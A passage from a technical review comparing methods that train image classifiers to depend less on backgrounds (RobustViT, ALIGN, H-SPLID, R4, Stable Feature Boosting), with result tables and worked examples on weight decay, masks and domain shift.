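The two teams also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on six ImageNet classes with masks. They added noise to the object and to the background, and scored how much more the network's accuracy depended on the object. Heo and colleagues raised this score from 47.9 to 65.0 with search and the gradient penalty, while accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6%. The gradient penalty alone improved the score much less and lowered accuracy by 8 points. R4 with search raised the score from 48.5 to 68.5, while accuracy stayed at 99.1%. With only six classes the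 task is easy, so these networks could rely less on the background and still be accurate.

The interval version of R4 lost accuracy rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the network's size by adding or removing layers without retuning the other settings. The sampling and search versions were more stable.

### Weight decay and the value of masks

All these methods could owe part of their gains to making the network smoother in general. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of all the network's weights, does this without any masks. Ghitu and colleagues trained networks with masks for fewer and fewer images, leaving all other settings unchanged, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed for every method that used weight decay. When they also varied the weight decay on the corner-patch digits, the older methods quickly lost accuracy as it moved away from its tuned value, while the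 share of images with masks made no visible difference. R4 with search behaved similarly. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that weight decay may be the main control on robustness in many earlier methods, or at least that those methods need it.

This changes how to interpret another test by Ghitu and colleagues, in which the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex rapidly lost accuracy as masks became scarcer, while R4 with intervals stayed accurate until no masks were left. They had reduced the weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. Since scarce masks did little harm when weight decay stayed fixed, the older methods probably lost accuracy because their weight decay was reduced. R4 with intervals used no weight decay on this dataset, so the reduction could not have affected it. Its collapse without masks is good evidence that its gains on this dataset come from the masks.

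Weight decay may help less with real backgrounds, because it penalizes a cue in a few pixels more than one spread over a large background. Suppose a linear model can read the same cue from each of n pixels. To get a score of 1, it needs a weight of 1/n on each pixel, so the sum of squared weights is 1/n. This sum is about 0.06 for a patch of 16 pixels, but 0.00001 for the 90,317 background values of a photograph. On the skin lesions with corner patches, a harder task, masks did matter slightly for most methods, but weight decay remained one of the most important settings.

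The tests with corrupted masks provide another check. If R4 only smoothed the network, misplacing the masks would not have lowered its accuracy.

### Correcting the heat map of a vision transformer

Some methods penalise a heat map instead of a gradient. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet. Their method, RobustViT, uses the transformer's attention weights and their gradients to compute a map R with values from 0 to 1. The loss pushes the map towards 0 on the background and towards 1 on the object, with the object term weighted about a seventh as heavily as the background term. A third term trains the network towards its own original prediction, because accuracy collapses without it. The fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes.

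Averaged over seven transformers, accuracy changed as follows.

| Test images | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.8 points |
| ImageNet-A, natural photographs chosen to be difficult | +5.8 |
| ObjectNet, objects with controlled backgrounds and viewpoints | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R, artworks and other renditions | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | +0.9 |

The method helped least on drawings and renditions, which often have no background or a uniform one. Chefer and colleagues give this as the likely reason, and the pattern fits reduced reliance on the background better than general smoothing. But ImageNet-A and ObjectNet differ from ImageNet in more than their backgrounds. The third term also makes the networks more confident, and the averages do not separate its effect from that of the map. Automatically generated masks worked about as well as hand-drawn ones.

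Chefer and colleagues compared their method, RobustViT, with the gradient penalty, applying both as fine-tuning. A medium-sized transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.0% to 18.9% with the gradient penalty and to 24.1% with RobustViT. Its accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 0.4 points with the gradient penalty and fell by 1.2 points with RobustViT. RobustViT therefore changed the network more, and a stronger gradient penalty might have closed some of the difference. They report that the penalty's settings were hard to tune for transformers, whose input gradients are less stable.

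### ALIGN

ALIGN, the method of Hong and colleagues, learns its own masks. It trains a classifier and a second, small network, the masker, in turns. For each image, the masker outputs a soft mask M with values between 0 and 1. Its main loss is

(p_y(M ⊙ x) − p_y((1 − M) ⊙ x) − 1)²

where p_y is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The loss is small if the classifier recognises the class from the kept part of the image and fails on the removed part. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then trains on cross-entropy plus a penalty that pulls its Grad-CAM map towards the mask. Another term blends pairs of images from the same class and requires the heat map of the blend to match the blend of their heat maps.

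ALIGN therefore never penalises the background gradient, which is what the theory of Hong and colleagues is about.

Nothing in the masker's loss refers to objects either. If the classifier recognises cows by the grass alone, the mask that best separates what the classifier can use from what it cannot is a mask of the grass, and the penalty pulls the heat map towards it. So ALIGN can only work if the classifier already relies mostly on the object when the masker starts to learn.

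Hong and colleagues tested it on VLCS, which has four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita, which has images from four camera-trap locations. They trained a network on each collection or location, then tested it on held-out images from the same source and on images from the other three, which gives 12 transfers per benchmark. The table gives average accuracies calculated from their results. The comparison methods also use information about which pixels matter. SGT trains the network to give the same answer when unimportant pixels are hidden, DRE trains it to keep its explanations consistent, and SGDrop discourages it from relying on a few small regions.

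| Test | Standard | SGT | DRE | SGDrop | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS, same collection | 86.7% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 86.4% | 87.4% |
| VLCS, 12 transfers | 64.6% | 63.4% | 64.2% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| Terra Incognita, same location | 78.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Terra Incognita, 12 transfers | 31.1% | 33.7% | 32.7% | 34.5% | 31.8% |

On VLCS, ALIGN was the most accurate method in 8 of the 12 transfers, in one case by 0.01 percentage points. On average it was 1.3 points more accurate than standard training, but it was less accurate in four transfers.

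Terra Incognita is the more relevant test, because the background changes with each camera. ALIGN came first in only 1 of the 12 transfers there, and its average was below those of SGT, DRE and SGDrop. Its whole advantage over standard training comes from the transfer it won, from location 38 to location 100, where accuracy rose from 18.8% to 43.0%. Over the other 11 transfers, ALIGN averaged 30.8% and standard training 32.3%. ALIGN also gained more at familiar locations (2.1 points) than at new ones (0.7 points), whereas a method that works by reducing reliance on the background should gain more at new ones.

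The results look better when measured by AUC, which is how well a network's scores rank images of a class above other images. Average AUC over the 12 camera-trap transfers rose from 47.6 with standard training to 53.3 with ALIGN, the highest of the five methods. The scores may therefore contain useful information that the final predictions do not use. But random ranking gives an AUC of 50, so all five methods did poorly.

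Hong and colleagues also replaced the learned mask with simpler ones. One used the brightness of each pixel, which trains the classifier to produce a heat map that is bright where the photograph is bright. On VOC2007, one of the four collections in VLCS, accuracy was 86.90% with the brightness mask, 86.91% with the learned mask and 85.61% with no mask. Brightness does not identify objects, so most of the gain there may come from having any target for the heat map. On the other three collections, the brightness mask did worse than no mask. The learned mask improved on no mask by 0.8 points on one of them and made almost no difference on the other two. The tables don't report the spread between runs, so differences of this size are hard to interpret.

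### Separating features without masks

Miklautz, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *H-SPLID*, avoid masks and heat maps altogether. Their method works on the network's last hidden layer, a list of numbers called features from which the logits are computed by weighted sums. It divides the features into a salient group, which alone determines the logits, and a group for everything else. The loss has five terms:

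- cross-entropy, computed from the salient features
- the squared distance of each image's salient features from the average of its class
- the squared distance of its other features from the average of all images
- the statistical dependence between the input image and the salient features
- the statistical dependence between the label and the other features

Let V be the variance of a feature over all images and W its average variance within a class. If the two distance terms have weights λ_s and λ_n, a feature counts as salient when λ_n V is larger than λ_s W. For example, if λ_s is four times λ_n, a feature is salient only if W is less than a quarter of V, which means that more than 75% of its variance lies between classes.

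This rule removes features that vary regardless of the label, which may not be the background features that cause trouble. In the two-feature example, the object and the background each have a variance of 1 within a class and 2 overall, so the rule either keeps both or removes both. Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge that if an object always appears in the same context, the method cannot separate the two without outside knowledge.

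They prove that the average change in output after a small change in the image is at most proportional to the size of the change, the square root of the number of salient features, and the dependence between image and salient features. The bound leaves out a remainder that is negligible only for small changes, so it gives no guarantee for a new background, unlike the path argument, which holds at any distance.

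For the main test, Miklautz and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it with each method for 20 more epochs, or passes through the data. They then tested each resulting model on CounterAnimal and on ImageNet-9 images, using 368 detailed classes for the latter instead of the nine broad ones.

| Test images | Standard training | Penalty on active features | H-SPLID |
|---|---|---|---|
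| ImageNet-9, unedited | 74.0% | 74.8% | 76.7% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 51.2% | 56.4% | 59.5% |
| CounterAnimal, easy backgrounds | 78.3% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| CounterAnimal, hard backgrounds | 58.4% | 58.1% | 60.6% |

H-SPLID raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 8.3 points, the largest gain of any method tested. A plain penalty on feature sizes in the last hidden layer gave 5.2 of these points, so much of the improvement comes from using fewer features. On CounterAnimal, H-SPLID raised accuracy in both groups by about 2 points and left the gap between them almost unchanged, at 19.7 points instead of 19.9. Part of that gap comes from the animals, so a method that affects only the background could not fully close it, but the part that comes from the background did not visibly shrink either.

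Tests on photographs of four animals, with tiny changes designed to cause errors, also suggest that H-SPLID makes the network more stable across the whole image, not particularly on the background. When the changes covered only the background, accuracy rose from 34.4% with standard training to 57.5% with H-SPLID. When slightly smaller changes covered the whole image, it rose from 34.2% to 58.9%.

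### Shortcuts that a mask cannot reach

Ghitu and colleagues cite Zhiheng Li and colleagues' *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) as evidence that suppressing one cue strengthens others. They reply that the problem is finding the cues and drawing the masks, and that their method works if the masks are complete.

A mask that marks every background pixel covers the grass, the fence and the sky at once, but some cues about the background lie on the object. Suppose grass reflects a faint green tint onto a white cow. Let b be the greenness of the ground, with mean y and variance 1 within each class, and let the tint be b plus independent noise of variance 1. When the classifier can use b, the tint adds no information about the class, so its best weight is 0. When a penalty prevents the use of b, the tint's best weight rises to 2 divided by its variance of 2, which is 1. The classifier then gets its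 information about the ground from object pixels. Its background gradient is zero and the bound for paired images still holds, but real cows on sand lack the tint, so their predictions can still differ from those for cows on grass.

ISIC may contain such a cue. Heo and colleagues note that the benign images with patches consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale, which could make them easy to classify even without the patch. The masks cover only the patch, so they don't capture this difference in scale.

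### Whether to remove the background at all

Several researchers object that backgrounds contain useful information, which training should not suppress in every image. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell for many classes, but for others it fell only slightly or rose. They conclude that suppression should depend on the image. Their method uses a separate classifier to estimate whether each background raises or lowers the probability of the correct class, and corrects the training target accordingly. They report better accuracy than comparable methods on ordinary and deliberately altered images.

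The measurement shows that classifiers use backgrounds, but not that this use is safe. If a classifier loses accuracy on a class when the background is removed, it may also fail on that class in a new place. The estimate of whether a background helps comes from a classifier trained on source images, so grass behind a cow counts as helpful even if grass makes a cow less likely in the target domain.

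*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the change of domain. It shows that, within any one domain, the background improves the best possible prediction whenever it carries information about the label that the object does not. To use this information in a new domain, a classifier has to learn how background and label are linked there, without labels from that domain.

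They build on Stable Feature Boosting, a 2023 method by Eastwood and colleagues, which uses the object to relearn the meaning of the background. Suppose a classifier that sees only the object is right for 84.1% of cows and 84.1% of camels, as in the two-feature example. In the target domain, it labels 30% of the animals on grass as cows. If q is the true share of cows on grass, then

0.841q + 0.159(1 − q) = 0.30

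which gives q = 0.21. Grass now indicates a camel, and the system has found this out without a single label. When the link between background and label is fully reversed, a classifier with the corrected link reaches 92.1% in the two-feature example, while the object alone gives 84.1% and the uncorrected classifier 50%.

Stable Feature Boosting assumes that the relation between object and label is the same in every domain, which fails if cows become rarer. Li and colleagues therefore estimate how common each label is. They also use the background to judge which source domain an image resembles, and weight a set of domain-specific predictors accordingly. They report higher accuracy than Stable Feature Boosting and than methods that discard the background.

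The calculation works only if the object classifier has the same error rates on every background. Suppose it is sensitive to grass, and labels 95% of cows and 40% of camels on grass as cows. With the same true share of 21%, it would label 51% of the animals on grass as cows, and the formula would return q = 0.52. The system would then treat grass as uninformative about the label. A classifier with low background sensitivity is therefore useful even to someone who wants to use the background, because it provides the reference for relearning how the background relates to the label.
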